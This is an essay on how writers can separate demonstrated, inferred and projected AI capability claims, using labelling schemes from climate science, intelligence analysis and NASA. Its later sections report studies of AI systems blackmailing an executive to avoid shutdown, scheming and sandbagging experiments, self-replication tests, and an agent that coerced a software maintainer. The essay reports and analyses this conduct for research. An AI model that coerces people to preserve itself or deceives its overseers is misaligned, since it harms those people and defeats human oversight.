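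Dismissals go out of date faster for some tasks than for others. If the length of checkable software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling at the recent rate, a limit stated today will be about ten times too low in a year. Making coffee and choosing a research direction show no comparable trend, and a limit observed today might last much longer. A sceptic writing in December 2026 can justifiably say that six named models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees, but the claim that AI will still fall short in 2028 is a projection and needs separate support.

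## Do labels of certainty work? Evidence from other fields

Even when a writer names the AI system tested and gives the date, readers may still not know how well the evidence supports a claim. AI safety writers have no common set of labels for this, but climate scientists, intelligence analysts and space engineers have used such labels for decades. Psychologists have tested whether readers understand some of them, and other researchers have checked whether news stories keep the cautions that university press releases attach to health claims.

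### Likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, gives its authors two scales, likelihood and confidence. Likelihood is how probable an outcome is. Confidence is how far the authors trust a finding, on five levels from very low to very high. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) tells authors to judge confidence from the quality and consistency of the evidence and the degree of agreement.

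Someone can give even odds with high confidence after tossing a coin 10,000 times, or with very low confidence when judging a fight between two boxers they know nothing about. Under the guidance, authors should not write "about as likely as not" when they don't know. When Anthropic said it could not rule out a dangerous ability in Claude Opus 4, it was reporting low confidence rather than a likelihood.

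US intelligence analysts also keep the two apart. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the rules in its directive ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Like the IPCC's guidance, it has seven terms for likelihood, but the probability ranges differ.

| IPCC term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
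| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

Climate scientists call an 85% chance "likely," while American intelligence analysts call it "very likely." NATO uses a third scale, on which "likely" means 60–90%, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*.

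American intelligence analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" breaks this rule, which presumably exists because a hurried reader might remember only "high" and "attack". Analysts must also separate what their sources reported from what they assumed or concluded, and explain what would follow if an assumption proved wrong. The rules grew out of the failure of the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which used confidence language without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University. That estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to require, in a 2004 law, that agencies check how well their reports express uncertainty.

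Two of the IPCC's rules would help with common problems in writing about AI. If one finding depends on another, authors should consider rating the two separately. They can then say that an outcome is almost certain if some event happens, while admitting that the event itself is doubtful. This prevents the mistake Nordmann complained of, in which writers drop the "if". The IPCC also allows authors to state a finding as plain fact when the evidence is overwhelming, so they don't have to hedge everything.

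Having a scale doesn't ensure that people use it well. *Confident, likely, or both* notes complaints that IPCC authors applied their scale inconsistently and that the differences between its parts remain unclear. In The Cipher Brief, a writer on intelligence work calls the ICD 203 scale "restrictive and cumbersome" and says analysts seldom consult it. This is one person's impression, but it fits what experiments have found about readers.

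### Readiness levels and forecasts to investors

Engineers at NASA, the US space agency, label how far a technology has got. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, the researcher Stan Sadin devised a seven-level scale in 1974, and the agency adopted the present nine levels in the 1990s. In simplified form, they are:

1. Researchers have observed and reported the basic principles.
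2. Somebody has proposed a use for them.
3. Analysis and experiments show that the critical function works.
4. Components work in a laboratory.
5. Components work in a realistic simulation of the operating environment.
6. A prototype works under realistic conditions.
7. A prototype of the whole system works where it will be used.
8. The finished system has passed its tests.
9. The system has worked on a real mission.

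NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* lists the documents a project needs to complete each level, such as test results that match earlier predictions. At level 2, the application is still "speculative", and no experimental proof supports it. On this scale, an AI model that takes over a simulated company network is at about level 5, and one that criminals have used to take over real companies would be at level 9.

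A readiness level describes the kind of evidence behind a technology, much as the labels "demonstrated" and "projected" do for a capability claim. It does not indicate how likely the technology is to reach the next level, or when. A device at level 3 might be in use within two years or might never work outside the laboratory.

US securities law gives companies a reason to label their forecasts. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors who sue a listed company over a failed forecast generally lose if the company identified the statement as forward-looking and attached "meaningful cautionary statements". The cautions must name important factors that could make the results differ from the forecast, so a general remark that the future is uncertain isn't enough. For example, a company that forecasts that its next AI model will double its revenue could usefully caution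 that the model still fails a third of its reliability tests.

Even without the label, investors have to prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false or misleading. The protection applies only to statements about the future, so a company that falsely says its model already does a task can't claim it by calling the statement forward-looking. The law excludes a company's first sale of shares to the public. It also excludes companies that do not yet file public reports, so it did not cover what OpenAI and Anthropic said while they were private.

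The rule encourages companies to separate forecasts from present facts, which would be useful in announcements about AI. But it protects a company from lawsuits whether or not anyone reads the warnings. Lawyers therefore have a reason to list every risk they can think of, and a reader can't tell from a long list which risks the company takes seriously.

### What readers make of "very likely"

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, some of them slightly altered. For each sentence, participants estimated the probability the writers had in mind. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The other two groups saw a numerical range beside each probability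 term, either the IPCC's own or a narrower one.

Among people who read the sentences without numbers, 53% of estimates fell outside the IPCC's ranges, compared with 41% among those who saw numbers beside the words. Most errors were towards the middle of the scale. A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%, when the IPCC means at least 90%. The median reading of "very unlikely" was 33% without numbers and 17% with them, although the IPCC means at most 10%.

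The experiment may exaggerate how badly people misread "unlikely" and "very unlikely". To get enough sentences with these terms, Budescu and colleagues reworded some that had originally said "likely". One reworded sentence read that it was very unlikely that heatwaves would *not* continue to become more frequent, and some participants may have lost track of the negatives. The rewording doesn't explain why people also misread "very likely".

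*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a much larger study that found the same pattern in almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. When people had the table, only about 19% of estimates for "very likely" matched the IPCC's meaning, compared with 37% when the sentence also gave the numbers. For "very unlikely", the share rose from 16% to 32%. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most people took one "very likely" sentence about heatwaves to mean a chance of about 70%.

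Even when they could see the numerical range, most people gave an estimate outside it. Some may have given their own opinion about the climate instead of the authors'. The IPCC's overlapping ranges may also have confused people, since anything "very likely" is also "likely".

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the US intelligence scale, whose ranges don't overlap. They gave 924 people eight statements from intelligence reports, in one of four formats. Participants gave a minimum, a maximum and a best estimate for what each term meant. The last two columns show how well their ranges matched the official ones.

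| Format | Best estimates inside the official range | Overlap, Wintle and colleagues | Overlap, Mandel and Irwin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 59% | 32% | 51% |
| Table that opens on a click | 64% | 39% | 60% |
| Pop-up when the cursor is over the word | 65% | 40% | 60% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 82% | 66% | 82% |

The overlap figures differ because Wintle and colleagues marked people down for giving a range narrower than the official one, even when the narrower range lay entirely inside the official one. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, reanalysed the data without that penalty. Agreement was higher in every format, but it was still far higher for brackets than for the other formats.

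The table and the pop-up did little good partly because people ignored them. Only 47% of those who had the table opened it, and those who did consulted it for about two of the eight statements. Someone skimming a 200-page report on an AI model is even less likely to look up a definition in an appendix than these participants, who were taking part in a study about what the words meant.

The success of the brackets is less impressive because participants could do well by copying the number they had just read. The experiments therefore show that people notice a number in the sentence, but not that it helps them make better decisions. Still, someone who has noticed the number at least starts from what the author meant.

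Even experts interpret labels of certainty differently. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that when 19 professional avalanche forecasters put a number on "very likely", their answers ranged from 28 to 90 out of 100.

Budescu also suggests redefining the terms to match what people already think they mean. When he and his colleagues worked out new ranges from American answers and applied them to British and Australian ones, agreement rose from 26% to about 40%. Part of this gain probably comes from the wider ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely", since more answers fall within a wider range. Scientists using the new scale would also need another way to express 97% certainty.

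People also respond to how precise a number is. In the 2009 experiment, those who saw a five-percentage-point range beside "very likely" gave ranges of their own about 11 points wide, compared with 23 for those who saw the IPCC's wider range. A narrow range is useful if the evidence justifies it, but participants could not check whether it did, so readers will probably believe a writer who prints "90–95%" based on a guess.

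### How caveats get lost

A label can also disappear before it reaches most readers. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) traced this for health research in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*. They compared 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the journal articles they described and any resulting news stories, 668 in all. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article.

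| Exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories containing it, if the press release did | News stories containing it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmer advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A stronger claim of cause from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Results from animals, cells or simulations applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration in news stories was already in the universities' own press releases, though scientists often blame journalists for hype. This study could not prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because press officers and journalists may both be prone to exaggerate the same findings. But journalists work from press releases, so many of them probably copied it.

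Exaggerated press releases were not clearly more likely to make the news. In each of the three categories, they did so about seven percentage points more often than the others, for example 57% against 50% for claims about causes. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a gain of about 20 points.

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomised trial with nine British press offices. Before an office issued a press release, the researchers suggested changes chosen at random. For some releases, they suggested matching the headline and main claim to the evidence, such as changing "wine increases cancer risk" to "wine may increase cancer risk" if the study had found only a correlation. For others, they suggested adding a sentence explaining whether the study could establish a cause. Some releases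 got both suggestions, and the control group got only an irrelevant wording change. The trial covered 312 press releases and 2,257 news items.

The study found no clear loss of coverage. Of the press releases for which the researchers suggested claims that better matched the evidence, 55% made the news, the same share as among the others. This is limited evidence that caution doesn't put journalists off, because press offices had already become more careful on their own. The main claim matched the evidence in 91% of the releases with a suggestion and 82% of those without one, so the two groups would have received similar coverage even if caution did put journalists off.

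The randomised comparison is more informative about separate caveats. The suggestions raised the share of releases with a separate caveat from 17% to 40%, while coverage was three points lower, at 53% against 56%. If the added caveats caused the whole difference, each one lowered a release's chance of coverage by about 13 percentage points (3 ÷ 0.23). But the difference could be due to chance, so there may have been no loss. Releases with a caveat were covered more often than those without one, 66% against 52%, but press offices had decided which releases to put caveats in and may have chosen the more newsworthy studies. Adams and colleagues are right that caution is unlikely to ruin a story's chances, though their trial can't rule out a moderate loss of coverage.

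The trial also suggests that journalists are more likely to keep caution when it is part of the claim than when it is in a separate sentence. For studies that had found only a correlation, 64% of news stories worded their main claim cautiously if the press release had done so, compared with 34% if it had not. Only 20% of news stories included a separate caveat when the press release had one, and almost none did when it had not. These comparisons also ignore the random assignment, but it is hard to see where most journalists would have found the caveat if not in the press release.

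### What carries over to AI

The findings about readers probably apply to AI, because they concern how people read ordinary words. If a report says a model "can probably" do something, one reader will take that to mean a 55% chance and another a 90% chance, and defining the phrase in an appendix will not help much. None of the experiments tested words such as "demonstrated" or "projected", which people may also misread.

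The findings about the news apply less directly to AI. Sumner and colleagues could measure exaggeration because they could compare every press release with a journal article. When an AI company announces a new ability, the announcement is often the only account of the work, so there is no more careful one to compare it with. But claims about AI spread by similar routes. Most of the press kept the label on Amodei's 2023 projection, while Ursula von der Leyen dropped her own qualifier, "some expect," within three months.

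AI also changes faster than the fields that developed these systems. In November 2025, governments had still not agreed on a timetable for the IPCC's current round of reports, two years after it began, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025). A NASA manager said a quieter jet-engine nozzle had had an "almost meteoric rise" through the readiness levels because it took only seven years. Claude Mythos Preview improved markedly between two versions tested about a month apart. If a committee took a year to agree on a label for such a model, few people would still be using the model by then.

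Readiness levels are also hard to apply to AI. NASA explains that a major improvement to a working technology starts again at level 1, while the original stays at level 9. A new AI model usually keeps most of its predecessor's abilities, so starting again at level 1 would badly understate what it can do. Giving it the old model's level without a test would mean inferring its abilities, sometimes wrongly. The scale also assumes that engineers know what they are trying to build, but developers of general-purpose models often find out what a model can do only after training it. An ability can therefore go from level 2 to level 5 in an afternoon of testing.

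Access to the evidence is another difference. For the IPCC, the most robust evidence comes from several independent lines of research that agree. If only the developer can run a model, there is one line of evidence, however many tests the company performs. The intelligence standard suits this situation better because it is meant for readers who will never see the underlying evidence. Analysts who follow it describe a source's access, motives and possible bias, and consider whether someone is deceiving them. A journalist could do the same for a company's claim about an unreleased model.

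In all of these systems, someone other than the speaker also has a say. Teams of IPCC authors agree on their labels and must publish their reasoning, ODNI reviews the agencies' reports, and a judge can decide that a company's cautions were not meaningful. No organisation does this for claims about AI. The *International AI Safety Report* surveys the evidence much as the IPCC does, but it doesn't grade each company's announcements, and Anthropic decides for itself whether a model has crossed the company's own thresholds.

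A convention can spread without enforcement. In the two years before the trial by Adams and colleagues, fewer than 10% of the press offices' releases about correlations included an explicit caveat about causation. During the trial, more than 30% of the drafts included one before the researchers had suggested any changes. But those offices had volunteered for a study of accuracy. A university also loses little by saying that wine "may cause" cancer instead of "causes" it, while an AI company trying to raise billions of dollars has much more to lose by calling an ability "projected".

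## How to mark what is shown and what is projected in AI safety writing

Writers should mark how well a capability claim is supported in the sentence that makes it, because readers are more likely to notice a number or a caution there than in an appendix. The table gives the minimum marking for each status. The examples concern Model K, an invented system.

| Status | What the sentence must contain | Example |
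|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | The system, the date, the conditions and the success rate | In March 2026, Model K took over a simulated bank's office network in 4 of 10 attempts, after testers gave it a staff password. |
| Inferred | The indirect evidence, and what nobody has observed | Model K succeeded in the simulation, so it can probably take over a real office network with weak security, though nobody has seen it do so. |
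| Projected | The trend, model or forecast, a horizon and a probability | Extending the trend of the past two years, and allowing for a slowdown, we see a 60% chance that some model will break into a guarded bank's network by the end of 2027. |
| Hypothetical | An explicit "suppose" | Suppose that a model could break into any bank. Customers might then want to keep cash at home. |

Cases where a developer takes precautions against an unconfirmed ability need their own wording, such as "the developer treats Model K as if it had this ability, because tests could not rule it out".

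A projection can use a milestone instead of a calendar date. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* gives a probability of about 15% that the first AI systems able to speed up alignment research tenfold will scheme. Scheming roughly means secretly pursuing aims the developers did not intend. The essay explains why this estimate is lower than the 25% its author might have given in 2022. Readers may think 15% is far too low, but they can tell that it applies to those first systems and not to vastly superhuman ones.

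Many arguments mix shown and projected claims, and a conclusion is no better supported than the weakest step it needs. That step may be unstated. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They treat claims about the present and forecasts as "one code in two tenses". Optimists and pessimists about AI risk rarely disagreed about current facts, and their disputes over extinction were mainly about forecasts and causal claims. Guests stated 95% of their forecasts but left about a third of their causal claims unstated. The exact figures depend on how well the language models inferred unstated claims, but they suggest that writers should state their causal assumptions as well as mark facts and forecasts. For example, a writer who argues that an AI system will escape because it can break into networks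 should also explain why it would try.

### Tense, titles and charts

"Could" and "may" often leave it unclear whether a claim has been shown or is projected. "AI could help an amateur make a weapon" might mean that a model can do it today or that one might by 2030. The past tense suits a demonstration ("took over the network"), and "can" is fine with a success rate. A projection needs "will" with a probability and a date, and "would" should follow a stated assumption, such as one introduced by "suppose".

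Writers drop these distinctions first in titles. Anthropic's May 2026 post *Teaching Claude why* has a link below it to an article titled "AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter". The title sounds uncertain about what today's models can do, but the summary under it says small models may be "only months away" from this ability. "Small AI models may be able to copy themselves within months" would have been just as short and would have marked the claim as a projection.

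Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues do better in an abstract on the same subject. They tested five frontier models on the skills an AI agent would need to copy itself and keep running. They write that the models "do not currently pose a credible threat" but succeed at many components and are improving rapidly. Anyone who quotes the whole sentence will pass on both the finding and the trend. The sentence would be better with a date, because "currently" goes out of date without readers noticing.

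Charts need marking on the image itself, since people copy them without the captions. A common convention is a solid line for measurements and a dashed line for projections. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) uses it in a chart meant to show that AI progress has been steady, with no sign of AI improving itself. The solid line is labeled "observed", but El Louadi calculated it from the growth of computing used in training and an assumed relation between computing and performance. The line would therefore have been straight even if AI had greatly improved the methods of AI research, so the chart can't rule that out.

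### Standards that writers can already use

Bengio and colleagues separate risks that are already causing documented harm from those that remain uncertain but could be severe, and they say when a result comes from experimental settings. Both practices are easy to copy. Bengio and colleagues are less helpful about the future, because they call it plausible that by 2030 progress will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Those possibilities cover almost any outcome, and without probabilities a government can't tell which one to prepare for first.

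The most detailed standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), lists 28 criteria for how developers should describe benchmark tests of chemical and biological risk in the reports they publish with new models. A report should give the exact version tested, the safeguards in force, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and a comparison with human experts. Developers should also state in advance which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and predict how models will perform in the near future. If a detail would help an attacker, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

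In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports failed the same seven criteria. For example, none included a concrete statement of what evidence would overturn its conclusions. The companies had written the reports before the standard existed, so these gaps don't show that any company ignored it.

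Two of the omissions made models look less capable than they were. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model was ahead on three of six tests and roughly level on the rest, though one of the human scores came from a harder version of the test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's makers recommend a harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, an improvement that OpenAI's report didn't show.

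STREAM covers how developers report a test, but a well-reported test can still be a bad one. It also covers little of the reasoning from a score to a conclusion. Safety cases handle this better, because Lee and colleagues separate the argument from the claim and evidence it connects. Suppose a developer claims that Model K can't help a novice make a weapon, and its evidence is that the model failed 50 written tests. The argument is that any model able to help would have passed at least one of them, which a reader can reject while accepting the evidence.

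Lee and colleagues also want developers to update safety cases as new results come in, outside bodies to check them, and a registry to keep the approved versions. Updates matter for AI because a product may run on another company's model, which can change without notice. The safety case can then become wrong even though the product's owner has changed nothing. But safety cases are long documents for specialists, so they won't help someone who reads only a headline.

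El Louadi offers something much shorter, a table that ranks AI risks by evidence. It lists lost jobs, bias and concentrated power as observable, and misaligned superintelligence and self-improving AI as speculative. Separate columns cover the state of the evidence and how soon each risk might arrive. Keeping these apart is a good idea, but El Louadi does not do so in practice. He lists the evidence for misaligned superintelligence as "hypothetical" and the timing as "5-10+ years", but offers no forecast to support that timing. One of the two works he cites in the row, *AI 2027*, projected superintelligence within about three years.

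The fact that nobody has observed an ability is weak evidence about when it will arrive. On 30 November 2025, the date of El Louadi's paper, nobody had seen AI settle a famous open problem in mathematics either, but it did so about six months later. He also argues that 60 years without self-improving AI should make people more sceptical. But for most of those years no program could do useful AI research, so people would have seen no self-improvement whether or not it was possible.

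El Louadi also makes the opposite error in the table, listing a projection as an observation. Under "current impact", he enters more than 300 million jobs "at risk", but people still have those jobs. He could fix both problems by replacing the timing column with columns for the forecast, the forecaster and the probability, and leaving them blank where no forecast exists.

### Blackmail in a constructed test

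Writers find it especially hard to describe behaviour that has appeared only in situations designed to produce it. The best-known example is the blackmail experiment in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025.

The researchers had 16 models from several companies play "Alex", an AI system handling email at a fictional firm. The emails revealed that an executive called Kyle was having an affair and planned to shut Alex down that afternoon. In the main version, Alex also had instructions to serve American interests, a goal the firm was abandoning. Other emails closed off the honest options by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the board was out of reach. The researchers never told a model to blackmail anyone, but they kept revising the scenario to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave.

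The table shows how often Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle, out of 100 runs of each version.

| Version | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Conflicting goal and threat of replacement | 96% |
| The same, plus an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage | 37% |
| Threat of replacement by a model with the same goals | 86% |
| No conflict and no threat | 0% |

No model blackmailed anyone in the last version, which is good evidence that the conflict or the threat caused the blackmail. In the main version, blackmail rates ranged from zero for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 blackmailed Kyle in 80% of main-version runs but almost never when there was only a threat.

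For 96 successes in 100 runs, a standard 95% confidence interval extends from about 90% to 98%. That interval applies to reruns of the same scenario and can't be extended to real offices. Even a small change to the scenario mattered. In 500 further runs, the researchers added an instruction asking Claude Opus 4 to work out whether it was in a test or in real use. It blackmailed Kyle in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. Even if it had blackmailed him in every run where it gave no answer, the overall rate would have been at most 30%, so the added instruction cut the rate by more than half. Anthropic points out that more realistic scenarios might produce higher rates, since the model blackmailed more often when it said the situation was real.

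News reports left out these conditions in different ways. Axios' headline *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), about an earlier version of the test, was true but didn't convey what was new. Any model that can write a threatening email has the ability to blackmail. The new finding was about propensity, meaning how inclined a model is to do something, because this model had sent the threat unasked.

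The headline of Nolan (2025), *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals*, did not mention that the rate came from a simulation. The article explained the artificial set-up well, but it called DeepSeek-R1's 79% the lowest rate when seven of the 16 models had scored lower. DeepSeek-R1 was the lowest of the five models in the first chart of Anthropic's post. That chart showed only models that blackmailed often, and the chart with all 16 came much further down.

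By May 2026, press reports had exaggerated the claim. The 96% figure was the share of runs of a single scenario, but The Jerusalem Post reported misconduct in as many as 96% of "tested scenarios", which suggests that Anthropic tried many situations and the model misbehaved in nearly all of them. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* was headlined as an explanation of why Claude had blackmailed software developers, as if real developers had received threats.

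Anthropic is partly to blame. In its post, it attributed the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning", but also wrote that the research "in no way suggested" that models are prone to spontaneous blackmail. A journalist could quote either statement. A safer sentence for both Anthropic and journalists would be: "In a test published in June 2025, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 96 of 100 runs of a fictional scenario that left it no honest way to avoid being replaced."

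However, saying that something happened "in a test" isn't always enough. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes tests in which Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, although the models could reach real systems.

### The comparison with talking apes

A month after the blackmail post, twelve researchers at the AI Security Institute criticised this whole line of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025). They compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers recorded the most impressive moments without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every exchange between his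 own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. Funding for the field collapsed after he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on AI scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing hypotheses and control conditions, vague theory, and exaggerated wording. In one experiment, researchers told a model to give wrong answers, and it did. They presented this as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but the model may simply have been following instructions. Other researchers gave a model two conflicting goals and described the result as resistance to being shut down. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model might waver in the same way if it were told to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better, and that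 nobody would find this alarming.

Critics are right that the blackmail experiment reveals little about how often such behaviour would happen in practice. Their general complaint about controls applies less to this experiment, because Anthropic did run versions without a conflict or a threat. But those versions removed the model's motive for blackmail without restoring its honest options, so they can't show what a threatened model would do if it could appeal to the board.

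It is also hard to explain all the results as obedience. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 86% of runs when it had no assigned goal, and in 37% when an instruction forbade it. These results don't quite rule out obedience, though, because nothing in the first set-up prohibited blackmail, and in the second the prohibition competed with another instruction.

Summerfield and colleagues accept that researchers can't avoid every word that implies a mind, but want them to use such words only where the evidence justifies them. To deceive someone, for example, a model must give false information while keeping an accurate record of the truth. A model's ability to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use doesn't show that it knows when it is being tested itself. Thais similarly advises reporting a benchmark score instead of "understanding".

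Writers can go too far in avoiding language that implies a model has intentions. "The model produced text associated with coercion", for example, would hide what happened. It is usually best to describe the action. "The model threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown" is accurate whatever was going on inside the model, and clearer than "the model schemed".

Summerfield and colleagues answer eight likely objections, some more convincingly than others. One is that researchers don't believe today's models scheme and worry only about later ones. They reply that the papers imply otherwise, and cite the title "Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming". If the objection is right, those researchers have presented a projection as a demonstration. Another objection is that a model able to scheme is dangerous even if it isn't inclined to. They answer that people can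 tell a fully compliant model what to do, but so can criminals. They concede a third objection, that AI improves quickly and chimpanzees do not. Terrace's negative result about apes still holds after nearly 50 years, while a negative result about a model may not hold for its successor.

Later researchers accepted much of the criticism. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) agrees that experiments often show capability rather than propensity, but still finds the behaviour concerning and looks for cases outside the laboratory. *SchemeArena* (2026) measures capability and propensity separately. The models it tested included OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were far behind the best models when the paper appeared in September, so anyone who cites the results should name the models.

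*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) labels its new findings clearly, stating in the opening summary that "these are not real-world incidents". Lynch and colleagues ran each scenario 20 times per model, gave confidence intervals, and warned that the rates can't be used to rank models because the researchers had gone looking for failures. They also describe a real incident in which a volunteer rejected an AI agent's contribution to a software library, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. This demonstrates coercion by an AI agent in actual use, but not how common it is.

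### Three sentences rewritten

**A developer.** In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quoted Anthropic's Jack Clark as writing that, in "the near future", AI "could become capable enough to autonomously design, build and train" better versions of itself. A marked version would be:

> As of June 2026, no AI system has designed, built and trained a more capable successor without people. Based on the trend in how much of our research AI does, we estimate a 40% chance that one will by the end of 2028.

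The first sentence describes what exists now, so readers can't mistake the forecast for present fact. A date replaces "the near future", and a probability replaces "could". Naming the trend gives critics something to examine. The date and the 40% are placeholders, because only Clark can supply his own estimate.

**A campaigner.** Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title keeps its "if", so it doesn't make the mistake Nordmann complained of. But it doesn't say what "it" is or why everyone would die, and El Louadi objects that it presents a probability as a certainty. The first page of such a book could say:

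> Suppose someone builds an AI system far more capable than people at nearly everything, using methods like today's. We are 95% confident that it would kill everyone, because we do not think its developers could control its aims. We cannot test this on a system that does not exist, so our case rests on argument and on what smaller systems do.

The 95% figure is also a placeholder. This version defines the system and states the causal claim, which most of the disagreement is about. It needs no date, because the original claim is about what would happen, not when. The title could stay the same, since few readers expect a title to contain a full argument.

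**A sceptic.** El Louadi writes: "No architecture has ever demonstrated sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement." He could write instead:

> As of November 2025, I know of no published experiment in which an AI system kept improving itself without people choosing its goals and methods. In the experiments I reviewed, the gains levelled off after one or two rounds. I would change my mind if outsiders confirmed that a system had made three successive improvements of its own design.

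A date replaces "ever", and "I know of no published experiment" allows for work that companies keep secret. The last sentence commits him to a condition that others can check. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled would not meet that condition, because people were still directing the research, but it would be a good reason for him to re-examine his claim.

### Urgency, gaming and stale labels

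A warning can be both uncertain and urgent. The rewritten sentences are all longer than the originals, and a campaigner might object that the qualifications make an urgent warning easy to ignore. But if engineers think there is a 10% chance that a bridge will collapse tonight, the city should close it even though the collapse isn't certain. Summerfield and colleagues make a related point about scheming. The stakes shouldn't change how researchers judge the evidence, though they can change how much evidence people need before they act.

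A campaigner who says "we see a 20% chance" may still get less attention than one who says "we will all die". The trial with British press offices found no clear loss of coverage from more careful wording, but those releases weren't competing with rivals who claimed certainty, and nobody seems to have measured the effect for AI. Marking what is shown and what is projected at least causes little delay, since adding a date and a success rate takes a minute, while a new control experiment may take weeks.

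A more serious objection is that people can game the scheme. A developer could supply every item and still mislead people by choosing an easy test or making little effort to elicit the model's capabilities. A promoter could call a boast a projection and attach a 30% probability that nobody can check. Sceptics can game it too, by asking for stronger evidence each time someone meets their last demand.

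Three measures would make it harder to mislead readers about what has been shown and what is projected. Writers can say before a test which result would change their minds, as STREAM asks of developers. An independent body can confirm details that the public can't see. And anyone who publishes forecasts can keep a list of past ones with their outcomes, so that readers can check whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. These measures wouldn't stop someone determined to lie, but they would leave a record that could be used as evidence against them.

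Labels also go out of date, as the blackmail result shows. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards never blackmailed anyone in this test. "Claude blackmails people 96% of the time" was always a bad summary, and by then it was also wrong about the current models. heise overstated the improvement when it said the problem was now considered solved. In its system card for Haiku 4.5, Anthropic had declined to give full results for this group of tests because the model often said that it seemed to be in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real situation of that kind. The absence of blackmail has therefore been demonstrated only in the test, and good behaviour elsewhere is still an inference.

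Labels go out of date as models change, so a writer can date each one and state what result would change it. For example, a sceptic could write: "As of December 2026, AI agents have failed to answer two unpublished research questions to the satisfaction of the papers' authors. I will withdraw my claim that AI cannot do open-ended research if agents succeed on at least half of ten such questions, and I will check again in June 2027." Someone who expects AI to do such research soon could use the same ten questions and say how many failures by June 2027 would make them predict a later date.
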